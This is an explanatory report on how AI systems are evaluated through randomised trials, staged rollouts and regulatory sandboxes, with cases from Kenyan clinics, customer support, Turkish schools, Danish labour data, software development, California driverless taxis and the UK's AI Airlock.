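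Njeri was still using the tool in 2026. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial and PATH's chief AI officer, told Michigan Public that he was working to bring it to health systems around the world. So the trial's sponsor was pushing to expand the tool after the main result showed no clear benefit. There is a case for expansion, since the model costs about four cents per patient, the trial found no sign of harm, and spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient with AI. But Agweyu and colleagues caution that their trial was too small to rule out rare harms, and the four cents does not cover installing the software or training staff to use it.

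### Fewer errors and better health

Detecting an improvement in patients' health usually takes a far larger trial than detecting a reduction in errors in the notes. Suppose that AI reduced each of the outcomes below by 13%, the reduction in treatment errors in the first Penda study. The standard formula gives the following total sample sizes for the two groups combined, before any allowance for patients who share a clinician.

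| Outcome | Rate without AI | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment error in the notes | 57% | 1,400 |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 2% | 85,000 |
| Hospital admission or death within 14 days | 0.37% | 468,000 |

Even these totals may be too low. Many errors do no harm, so preventing 13% of errors would prevent less than 13% of failures. Agweyu and colleagues calculated that they needed about 9,000 patients by assuming that AI would halve treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. In hindsight, that assumption was optimistic, because the tool prevented about 13% of treatment errors.

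Mateen estimated that it would take about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The trial's organisers considered extending the trial but decided against it because of the work and expense. Penda handles about 400,000 visits a year, so the difficulty is following patients up rather than finding them. If PATH takes the tool to other countries, it could have clinics start using it in random order and count hospital admissions from their ordinary records. This would provide some of the evidence that the trial could not.

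Interval cancers are rare too, and MASAI needed more than 100,000 women just to rule out an increase of over 18%. That was still useful, because a screening programme short of radiologists mainly needs to know that AI is not much worse. AI Consult supplements the officer's work without replacing any of it, so the case for it depends on patients doing better, which is harder to show. A health ministry could reasonably accept fewer errors as grounds for a larger trial, as long as it does not treat them as proof that patients are healthier.

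### When doctors lose the AI

AI can also make doctors less accurate. Sánchez describes one trial in which wrong advice from a language model misled physicians even though they had been trained to use AI. Over time, doctors who rely on AI may also lose skills they no longer practise, and a comparison of doctors with and without AI would not reveal this.

The main clinical evidence for this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, software that highlights possible growths raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. But a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, looked at colonoscopies that doctors carried out without the software, before and after their clinics began using it routinely. Doctors found an adenoma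 in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

The drop is large, but the study had no comparison group of clinics that never adopted AI. Busier doctors or a change in which patients had the procedure without AI could also explain it. Sánchez treats the finding as a reason for further research rather than as an established effect.

The first Penda study suggests the opposite. The share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among officers who could see the alerts, and hardly changed among the others. Korom and colleagues interpret this as learning, but the tool was still running, so officers may only have learned to write notes that avoided red responses. Whether clinicians learn could also depend on how a tool works. AI Consult comments after an officer has written something down, whereas the colonoscopy software points to growths while the doctor is still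 looking for them.

If the loss of skill is real, withdrawing an AI system could leave patients worse off than before the trial, and a limited deployment would be harder to reverse than it seems. Researchers could check by switching the system off on a few randomly chosen days and comparing the results with those of clinics that never had it, but patients treated on those days might get worse care. A safer test would have doctors from both groups search recordings of past procedures without help from AI, though they may pay closer attention in a test than on an ordinary day.

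## Trials and staggered rollouts in workplaces and schools

Researchers in workplaces and schools have compared how people perform with AI and after losing access to it, with conflicting results. Customer-support agents at an American software company kept some of their gains when their AI assistant broke down. Turkish pupils who practised maths with a chatbot did worse in the following exam than pupils who had practised without one. The agents and the pupils with the chatbot both did much better while they had the tool, but studies of whole labour markets have not found effects that large.

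### A staggered rollout in customer support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024; final version in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2025) followed 5,172 support agents at an American company that sells software to small businesses. The agents, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions by chat. Of these, 1,636 received an AI assistant, mostly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. The assistant used OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to suggest replies, which the agents could edit or ignore.

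Start dates differed mostly for practical reasons. Each agent first had to take a three-hour online course, and its only two trainers had other full-time duties. The company had also paid for a limited number of users, so some agents got access only when others left. Managers sent members of the same team to different sessions so that someone was always free to answer customers. In October 2020, an average of 5% of a team had the assistant, and by January 2021, 70% did. In the months between, Brynjolfsson and colleagues could compare agents with and without the assistant who shared an office and a manager.

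The apparent benefit shrinks as the comparison becomes fairer. The first two rows below come from simple averages, and the last two come from the researchers' statistical estimates.

| Comparison | Gain in problems solved per hour |
|---|---|
| Agents with the assistant against agents who never got it (2.5 and 1.7) | 47% |
| Agents with the assistant against the same group beforehand (2.5 and 2.0) | 25% |
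| After allowing for the month and the location | 24% |
| After also allowing for each agent's usual performance and experience | 15% |

The first figure is too high because the agents who got the assistant were already faster than the others. The second and third are too high partly because agents improve with practice even without the assistant.

Managers chose who went first, so they might have picked people who were about to improve. To check, Brynjolfsson and colleagues replaced each agent's start date with the date when the first member of the agent's team got access. This raised the estimated gain from 0.30 extra problems an hour to 0.55. The managers' choices therefore probably don't explain the benefit, but the size of the benefit is less certain than a single figure of 15% suggests. The company had also run a small randomised pilot with about 50 agents in August 2020. The researchers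 had no data on its control group, so they compared the pilot's users with every other agent who lacked the tool and lost the advantage of randomisation.

Less skilled and less experienced agents gained the most, solving 30% more problems an hour. With the assistant, agents two months into the job did as well as agents without it who had been there for more than six. The best agents gained little, and the quality of their chats fell slightly. This is probably because the developer had trained the assistant on past chats, giving extra weight to those of top performers, so its suggestions passed their methods on to everyone else. During software outages, agents who had used the assistant still did better than they had before getting it, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely, which suggests they had learned from it.

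Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not tell what happened to jobs because they had no data on wages, total staffing or the skills of new recruits. If the number of customers stays the same, solving 15% more problems an hour lets a company do the same work in 13% fewer hours. It could cut staff, or it could hire more beginners because they become useful sooner with the assistant. The researchers also worried that later versions of the assistant would have less to learn from if top agents, who followed its suggestions more and more, stopped finding their own solutions.

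A trial at one company cannot show what would happen at others. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, where AI also shortened chats. Satisfaction had hardly changed at the American company, but Alibaba's customers gave higher ratings. They were no less likely to come back within three days, however, which suggests that the AI improved the conversation without solving more of the underlying problems. The AI also disrupted the work of the best agents. A company considering such a tool can reasonably expect faster chats but would need its own trial to learn whether customers' problems stay solved.

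### The Turkish maths trial

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. The pupils attended four 90-minute maths sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's curriculum. The researchers assigned about fifty classes to three groups. One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another used a chatbot much like ChatGPT, built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The third used a version that had the correct solutions and teachers' advice on common mistakes, and was instructed to give hints without revealing the answer. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*.

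Each session began with a lesson, followed by practice in which two of the groups had AI. All pupils then put everything away and took an exam with questions very similar to the practice problems. The table gives the textbook group's average score and the scores that the estimated effects imply for the other groups.

| Group | Practice, with AI for two groups | Exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28% | 32% |
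| Ordinary chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Chatbot that gives hints | 65% | 32% |

The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% compared with the textbook group, which had no AI, and the hint-giving chatbot raised them by 127%. In the exam, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the textbook group, while those who had used the hint-giving one did about as well as that group.

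Suppose an education ministry had decided to expand any tool that raised scores by at least 20%. Both chatbots would have easily met that threshold in the practice period, but neither would have met it in the exam. The practice score measures what a pupil and a chatbot can do together, while the exam measures what the pupil has learned, which is the result schools exist to produce. A ministry that relied on practice scores wouldn't have discovered its mistake by asking pupils, because those with the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the hint-giving one thought they had done significantly better in the exam.

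The ordinary chatbot also gave the right answers to the practice problems only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it repeatedly. But pupils did not do significantly worse on exam questions whose practice versions the chatbot tended to get wrong through faulty reasoning. Their most common message was "What is the answer?", and Bastani and colleagues conclude that the main problem was that pupils relied on the chatbot instead of working through the problems. If so, a newer model that makes fewer errors would not remove the harm, and it might give pupils more reason to copy.

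Pupils took the exam straight after the practice, so the trial shows what they had learned that day but little about what they would know at the end of the year. A later experiment, reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), had a more encouraging result. Undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, with or without AI. Those with AI scored higher on a test they took unaided just afterwards, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted among students who used AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them. However, if students chose how to use AI, those who asked for explanations may also have been more interested in the topic.

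The two experiments give schools more reason to test a particular way of using AI than to test AI in general. They also differ in the pupils' age, the subject and the task, any of which could explain why one found harm and the other a benefit.

### When teachers have the AI

A more recent school trial gave the AI to teachers. In spring 2025, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth randomly chose which teachers in a chain of Turkish private schools received a ChatGPT-based assistant adapted to the national curriculum (*Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*). The trial lasted ten weeks and covered 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils, according to FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*. Teachers mainly used the assistant to produce lecture notes, assignments and exams. The draft paper appeared in June 2026 and has not yet been peer-reviewed.

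Pupils whose teachers had the AI assistant found their classes less enjoyable and less interesting. Their motivation fell by 0.11 standard deviations, roughly a drop from the 50th percentile to the 46th for an average pupil. Average achievement did not change. But among classes with lower marks before the trial, those whose teachers had the assistant scored lower on standardised exams than those in the control group.

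In customer support, the weaker workers had gained most. The difference may be because the support assistant suggested replies based on what the company's best agents had written, and agents soon saw whether a reply had solved the customer's problem. A teacher who prints an AI-written worksheet may never find out that it was dull. Sungu suspects that stronger teachers revised what the AI produced and weaker ones used it unchanged, but the trial can't confirm this because the researchers didn't watch lessons or examine the materials.

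Teachers in the control group could use other AI tools, so the trial may understate the effect of relying on AI. The trial also shows why organisers should measure effects on people who don't use the tool themselves. If they had counted only the hours teachers saved, they could have found a benefit and missed the pupils' loss of motivation.

### Danish earnings and hours

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) studied chatbots by surveying workers across Denmark in 11 occupations that AI is likely to affect early, including software development, teaching and customer support. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered the latest survey, in late 2024. Statistics Denmark linked their answers to official monthly records of pay and hours, so the economists could compare chatbot users with non-users in the same occupation before and after ChatGPT's launch in November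 2022.

Workers who used chatbots with their employers' encouragement earned about 9% more than similar non-users without such encouragement. These users were already earning more before ChatGPT existed, so data from 2024 alone might have made the difference look like an effect of AI. After adjusting for the earlier gap, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or hours and could rule out an average change of more than 2%.

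The economists also found no effect on earnings among daily users, people who said they saved more than an hour a day, or people who had started using chatbots by late 2023, so weak use does not fully explain the lack of effect. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not employ more or fewer people than the others. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations has declined in Denmark, as it has in the United States, but the decline was not concentrated at workplaces that encouraged AI.

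The tasks people did at work did change. Most users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and some had new tasks, such as checking AI output. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported extra work because of AI, mostly from dealing with pupils' use of it.

Users were also more likely than non-users to have changed occupation since ChatGPT's launch, often moving to better-paid work. Humlum and Vestergaard think chatbots may help people enter unfamiliar jobs. But people who have just started a new job may have more reason to use a chatbot, so the link doesn't prove that AI helped them get it.

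### More code, fewer releases

In software, researchers can follow the gain from a single task to the finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used records from more than 100,000 GitHub developers between 2022 and 2026 to study tools that complete a line of code as a developer types, agents that edit code under supervision, and agents that work alone. The table shows the estimated output of developers who had adopted all three, relative to output without them.

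| Stage | Output with AI, as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code written | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The economists also examined four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's store, but their total use in their first three months had not risen in any of the four.

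These estimates come from a matched comparison, not a randomised trial. Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter to a developer who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. They did this because many apparent non-users today may be using AI privately, but anything else that changed during the year could affect the comparison. Developers may also adopt a tool just as they begin a large project, which could raise their output anyway. The economists found no such jump when they applied their method to coding tools without AI, which is reassuring. For the line-completion tools, they estimate a rise in commits of 36% to 40%, compared with a productivity gain of roughly 26% in earlier field experiments. The true effects may therefore be somewhat smaller than those in the table, though that would not explain why the gains shrink from one stage to the next.

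Their explanation is that people still have to review code, combine it and decide when to release it. In their model, if one stage produces A times as much as before and the human work at the next stage stays the same, output at the next stage is multiplied by

[θ × A^(−3) + (1 − θ)]^(−1/3).

Here θ is the percentage by which a stage's output would initially rise if it received 1% more from the stage before. The exponents come from the economists' estimate of how easily extra code can replace human effort. At a hypothetical stage where θ is 0.5, output rises by 24% if the previous stage produces 2.8 times as much, and by 26% if it produces ten times as much. Even an unlimited supply of code would not raise output noticeably further, so releasing more software would then require faster review.

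### Why the results disagree

A large gain on one task can have a small effect on a whole job. Suppose a chatbot makes someone 15% faster at a task that fills a fifth of the working week. It saves 13% of the time spent on that task, or 2.6% of the week. If the employer passes on a quarter of that saving as pay, earnings rise by about 0.65%, which is too small for Humlum and Vestergaard to detect. In an earlier version of their study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) estimated average time savings at 3%, close to the 2.6% in this example. The Danish result is therefore compatible with a 15% gain in customer support, where answering chats is most of the job. Multiplying that 15% by the number of office workers in a country would not give a sound forecast.

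Pay also may not reflect output. A worker who gets more done may earn no more, at least until the next negotiation, and the employer or customer may get the benefit. Humlum and Vestergaard provide strong evidence on whether chatbot users had been paid more by the end of 2024, but much weaker evidence on whether they had produced more.

A gain for one firm can come at another's expense. A company that answers customers faster may win business from a slower rival, and researchers running a trial inside the company would count the new business as growth. App developers also compete for people's time, and users of the writing aid compete for jobs.

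Comparing adopters with non-adopters can also miss an effect on both groups. If Danish employers without AI had stopped hiring beginners because they expected to need fewer of them, beginners' employment would have fallen in both groups, and the comparison would not have detected it. Humlum and Vestergaard think such effects were small. The 11 occupations kept a steady share of about 20% of the country's hours and earnings, and virtually all non-users said AI had not affected their pay. This is good evidence against a large national effect by the end of 2024, but it would not reveal a small one confined to people starting their careers.

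Studies also differ in whose gains they count. The 180% rise in commits applies to developers who had adopted the most advanced tools. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, studied the spread of AI among 160,097 developers. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States and that this raised quarterly code contributions by only 3.6%. Some of the difference comes from the tools and methods, but an average that includes light users will normally be lower than the gain among the keenest users.

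Opower's energy-saving letters worked best at the early sites, but later users don't always benefit less. In the customer-support rollout, managers chose which agents got access first. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found similar effects for agents who started early and late, so the first agents were not the ones with the most to gain.

Early studies could miss later benefits, because companies may spend months training staff and reorganising work before they see a return. They could also miss later harms, such as a loss of skill like the one researchers suspect among doctors who rely on AI in colonoscopy. But the results of long studies can become outdated. The Danish records end in December 2024, before developers widely used agents that could work on their own, so the two years of data cover tools that many people have since replaced.

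### What a better limited trial could measure

A limited trial could close much of the gap between measuring AI's effect on single tasks and measuring its effect on output. A software company could randomly assign whole teams to an AI coding tool, then six months later count releases, faults, active users and the hours colleagues spend reviewing code. The trial should include teams that would not have volunteered. Counting commits alone would favour whichever tool produced the most code, whether or not anyone used that code.

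Schools could do something similar over a year. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in British classrooms, found that the AI maths tutor LearnLM helped pupils correct their mistakes as well as human tutors working alone did. It measured this immediately, on the learning platform. The paper recommends that later studies give each pupil one kind of support throughout, follow pupils for several months and use outside standardised exams. If a ministry also randomised whole schools and tested pupils working without AI, it could learn whether the gains last and whether a teacher's use of AI affects the class. To see effects in the following year, it would have to make some schools wait that long for the AI.

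Trials can also become more demanding as a system spreads. IGC's *Adapt and scale*, a guide to government AI projects, describes an AI tool that sorts survey answers into occupation and industry codes for Zambia's statistics agency. The agency first used the tool in its own offices. The next step is to give it to field interviewers in a phased rollout, with randomised groups to measure its effect. This order makes sense because office staff can find obvious faults before the agency spends money on a large comparison.

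A trial inside a few firms can't show how an occupation's wages change when nearly every firm has AI, or whether employers elsewhere stop hiring beginners in anticipation. Randomising whole towns or occupations would capture some of these effects, but not those that work through national wage agreements or worldwide competition for app users' attention. To measure those, a government has to keep monitoring them after the trial. Denmark could do this fairly cheaply because it already had monthly records on every employee and only had to ask who was using AI. A country that starts collecting such data after a national rollout will have no record of earlier pay and hiring for comparison.

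## Driverless taxis opened city by city

A driverless taxi that misjudges a crossing can kill someone, whereas a bad suggestion from a customer-support assistant wastes a few minutes. California has allowed these vehicles onto its roads in steps since 2014, which is probably the longest-running staged deployment of an AI system that can kill.

### Three stages in California

At first, companies in California could test driverless cars only with a person behind the wheel. By early 2018, 50 manufacturers had permits for this, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Driverless Vehicle Testing, Use OK in California* (2018). From April 2018, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could also issue permits for testing with nobody at the wheel and for use by the public. A company that wants to carry passengers also needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission. A company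 with a pilot permit could give rides but not charge for them, according to San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA.

The company proposes the area and conditions in which its cars will drive, known as the operational design domain. In June 2022, for example, the commission let Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, charge for rides on some San Francisco streets between 10 pm and 6 am, at up to 30 miles per hour and not in heavy rain or fog. A company has to go back to the regulators to widen those limits.

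Companies with a testing permit had to report every crash and every time a car left automated mode. SFMTA notes that commercial deployment permits required neither report, so the state asked for less information just as fleets grew. Since 2021, a federal order has filled part of this gap by requiring companies to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

New rules that the DMV approved in April 2026 require 50,000 miles of testing at each phase for ordinary cars, as Fredly (2026) reported in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. That distance is too short to show much about injury risk. The robotaxi company Waymo estimates that human drivers have about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles on the city streets it uses. At that rate, an average driver would have an 83% chance of covering 50,000 miles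 without an injury crash, and a car five times as dangerous would have a 39% chance. The DMV also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle and its operation are safe, and has to rely mostly on it when judging the risk of rare harms.

### How far a car must drive to prove itself

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how much driving it would take to show that driverless cars are at least as safe as people. Their best-known figure, 275 million miles, follows from the rule of three, which puts the highest plausible death rate after n miles without a death at about 3/n. Americans were dying on the roads at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a fleet needs

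n = 3 × 100 million / 1.09 = 275 million miles.

A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take more than twelve years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show safety before release, at least for deaths and injuries. In practice, companies can gather enough miles only by carrying passengers, so the best evidence comes after regulators have approved the service.

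Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At millions of miles a week, it should have passed the required 275 million soon afterwards, but that requirement applies only to a record without deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. Counting that death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, even if the Waymo was not at fault.

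Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to compare fatal crashes. The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for city taxis because it includes freeways and country roads. And many versions of the software drove Waymo's miles, so even 435 million miles would not prove that the latest version is safe.

### Comparing crashes per mile

Driverless taxi fleets are too small for a useful comparison between cities that have them and cities still waiting. Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles in four urban areas where people drove 222 billion. Even if its cars had never crashed, the cities' crash totals would hardly have changed.

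Researchers therefore count the driverless cars involved in a given kind of crash and divide by the miles driven. They do the same for human-driven vehicles, using police records. Both figures have to count vehicles rather than crashes, because an average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles. Comparing the number of Waymo vehicles in crashes with the number of human crashes would make Waymo look almost twice as bad as it should.

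The main peer-reviewed results come from Waymo's own study of 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). It divided crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo has since applied the same methods to all 271.3 million miles.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
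|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Injury, vehicles at an intersection | 15 | 404 | 96% (94–98%) |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% (84–97%) |
| Injury to a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% (74–94%) |
| Injury, one vehicle into the back of another | 88 | 169 | 48% (36–58%) |

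The intervals are calculated from Waymo's counts and reflect only chance variation in them. They leave out uncertainty about the human benchmark, which is larger, because the calculation treats the human rate as exact.

Nearly half of the remaining injury crashes are in the last row. Other drivers probably caused most of them by running into a Waymo, since a separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, according to Streetsblog USA (2026). Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, which is right for a safety comparison because a car that brakes oddly can cause a crash even when the driver behind is legally at fault.

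### Disputes over the human benchmark

The independent study, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found 68% fewer crashes per mile, counting only those that a person would typically report to the police. Collision Repair Mag gives the underlying counts, 64 for Waymo and 900,509 for human drivers, which imply an interval of roughly 60% to 76% for the reduction. IIHS and Waymo agree that Waymo's cars crash much less, but they disagree sharply about where the reduction occurs.

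| City | IIHS, police-reportable crashes | Waymo, injury crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 71% fewer | 65% fewer |
| San Francisco | 35% fewer | 90% fewer |
| Austin | 4% more | 84% fewer |

The Austin figure from IIHS means little, because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, a distance over which an average human driver would have about two such crashes. Among the three cities with plenty of data, San Francisco is where Waymo compares worst with human drivers in the IIHS study but best in Waymo's own. The two studies cover different crashes and periods, but much of the San Francisco advantage in Waymo's study comes from the human benchmark. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.56 in Phoenix, while its estimates for human drivers were 6.71 and 1.95.

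Part of that gap reflects the choice of roads. Waymo weights the human crash rate towards the areas where its cars drive most. Dense areas have more crashes, so without this adjustment a taxi service that works mainly downtown would look worse than it is. The adjustment can't account for time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. Streetsblog USA suggests that the low IIHS figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable to the police.

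Under-reporting complicates comparisons between human drivers and driverless cars. NHTSA estimates that 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, while driverless-car companies have had to report even scrapes. IIHS judged that only 22% of 736 crashes involving automated cars were serious enough for a person to have reported them. Waymo corrects for this by raising the human injury rate to include the missing 32%. Without this correction, its reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on the estimate.

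Streetsblog USA also considers the average human driver too low a bar, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Comparing Waymo with the average is reasonable for estimating the cars' effect on today's traffic, but less useful to a city that could instead lower speed limits or enforce drink-driving laws. Waymo partly answers the objection with a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which also compared its cars with recent human-driven models. Bodily injury claims were 90% lower than for those newer cars and 92% lower than for human-driven cars in general. The reinsurer Swiss Re led an earlier, similar study with Waymo.

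Waymo's researchers chose the outcomes and the adjustments, so they could have favoured their employer, but the company publishes its mileage and a list of its crashes so that others can repeat the analysis. IIHS could not calculate crash rates for other operators because they did not publish their driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company by comparing the mix of crash types instead of the rates. However, if a company had twice as many crashes of every type, its mix would stay the same.

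A ride-hailing firm with both driverless and human-driven cars could make a better comparison by choosing at random which to send, so that people and software would drive similar trips at similar hours. Detecting a halving of injury crashes would take about 12 million miles in each group, which Waymo's fleet now covers within weeks or months.

### Cruise in October 2023

Cruise completed its first driverless ride in November 2021 and passed a million driverless miles 15 months later, according to its *One Million Driverless Miles* (2023). Even without a death, a million miles would have been too few to rule out a death rate 275 times that of human drivers. In August 2023, the utilities commission let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides at any hour throughout San Francisco, although the fire department had complained that driverless cars got in its way. About a week later, a Cruise car collided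 with a fire engine, and the DMV had Cruise halve its fleet while the agency investigated.

On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped. It then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

Cruise met the regulators the next day. The DMV later said that it had seen video only up to the first stop and had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise replied that it had shown the whole video. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection and had not pointed out the dragging. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing danger to the public and misrepresentation by the company. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide. In 2024, Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false report that left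 out the dragging, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business.

The staged rollout worked in one respect, because the DMV could take the cars off the road in a day and San Franciscans still had other ways to travel. But it had not exposed the fault beforehand. Pulling over after a collision is normally the right thing to do, and a test programme would have to be very thorough, or lucky, to include a person trapped under the car. The regulators also relied on Cruise to tell them what had happened. Because Cruise's mileage was not public, IIHS could count 50 police-reportable crashes involving its cars but could not say whether they crashed more or less often than human drivers.

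### School buses and closed freeway lanes

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta failed to stay stopped for one, and NHTSA opened an investigation the following month. The school district in Austin then reported 19 cases there. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's complaint that five of them happened after Waymo wrote that it had updated its software.

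Waymo updated the software again on 17 November and said it believed its cars now handled school buses better than people did. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts. In December it filed a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Education Week (2026) reported that the violations continued, and that by late January 2026 the district had documented 23 and the NTSB had opened its own investigation. In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the remedy had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes its finding that "a majority of incidents" came after the remedy date.

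The early stages of a deployment can easily miss a fault like this. A service that runs only from 10 pm to 6 am, as Cruise's first paid service did, never encounters a school bus. Crash statistics miss the fault too, because they don't count a car that passes a stopped bus without hitting a child. They also leave out incidents like the one reported by The Verge Today (2026), in which a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. The cameras on the district's buses that recorded the violations could also show how often human drivers pass a stopped bus. Comparing violations per stopped bus for Waymos and human drivers would test Waymo's claim directly.

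Freeways were another new situation for Waymo's cars. The company's published comparisons exclude them, so its low crash rates on city streets were little evidence of how the cars would handle closed lanes at 65 miles per hour. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that Waymo issued the recall in 2026 after several cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. In November the DMV barred the company from California's freeways. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that three cars had entered restricted zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and that another had tried to pass a police car that was slowing traffic.

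Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide and filed two more recalls, one for closed lanes and one for police hand signals. The recalls covered all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The whole fleet runs the same software, so a fault in one car is usually a fault in all of them, and with more cars on the road, it has more chances to hurt someone before engineers fix it. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times) reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. The DMV therefore acted before those incidents hurt anyone, and because it could withdraw permission for freeways alone, Waymo's taxis kept running on city streets.

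## Trials under government sandboxes and waivers

California created special permits for driverless cars. Most other uses of AI have no such permit, and some are currently illegal, for example because a program cannot hold a medical licence. A regulatory sandbox temporarily lets a few firms test such products under the regulator's supervision. The regulator may also grant a waiver, which is a promise not to enforce a particular rule during the test.

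A firm usually applies by describing its product and the legal problem it faces. The regulator chooses some applicants, agrees a test plan with each, and sets limits, such as how many people may use the product. The firm runs the test and reports the results, though the regulator can usually stop the test early. Afterwards, the firm may receive a licence, an extension, a report or nothing. A regulator can learn a lot this way, but no step requires a comparison group or a rule for which results should end the product's use.

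### Medical AI in the UK's AI Airlock

The MHRA, which regulates medicines and medical devices in the UK, runs a sandbox called the AI Airlock. Its second phase began in April 2025, and the last participants finished their analysis in May 2026. Seven of the 51 developers that applied got in, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026). Their products included a tool that writes consultation notes, one that summarises records when patients leave hospital, a weight-loss chatbot, and several tools that help diagnose cancer.

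Four of the seven took part only in workshops, where clinicians, officials, patient representatives and engineers worked through imagined cases. The other three also tested their products over about five months. The MHRA called some of these tests "real-world testing", but they used past or synthetic data, and the products played no part in decisions about care. That protected patients, but it also meant the tests couldn't show whether anyone's health got better or worse.

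The trials revealed faults that laboratory tests had missed. TORTUS, a note-writing tool, is meant to document a consultation without steering the doctor's decisions. Without safeguards, about 39% of real notes showed signs that it had gone beyond that purpose, and with safeguards about 20% did. A safeguard that removed invented content worked both in the laboratory and on real notes. Another, designed to resist users who try to manipulate the model, worked well in the laboratory but had no significant effect on real notes, because ordinary users weren't trying to manipulate it.

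TORTUS scored 98.9% for precision on real notes, and workshop participants worried that such accuracy would make doctors careless. A doctor who finds only one mistake in a hundred statements may stop looking for the next one. The MHRA concluded that, throughout a system's life, developers should monitor how carefully people check its output. It suggested tracking how long reviewers spend and how much they edit.

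Another product raised a problem with using human judgement as the standard. Octopath, which examines tissue samples, detected 32% more dividing cells than pathologists did, and chemical staining suggested that many of the extra cells were in fact dividing. A test that scored Octopath only on agreement with pathologists would have counted those detections as errors.

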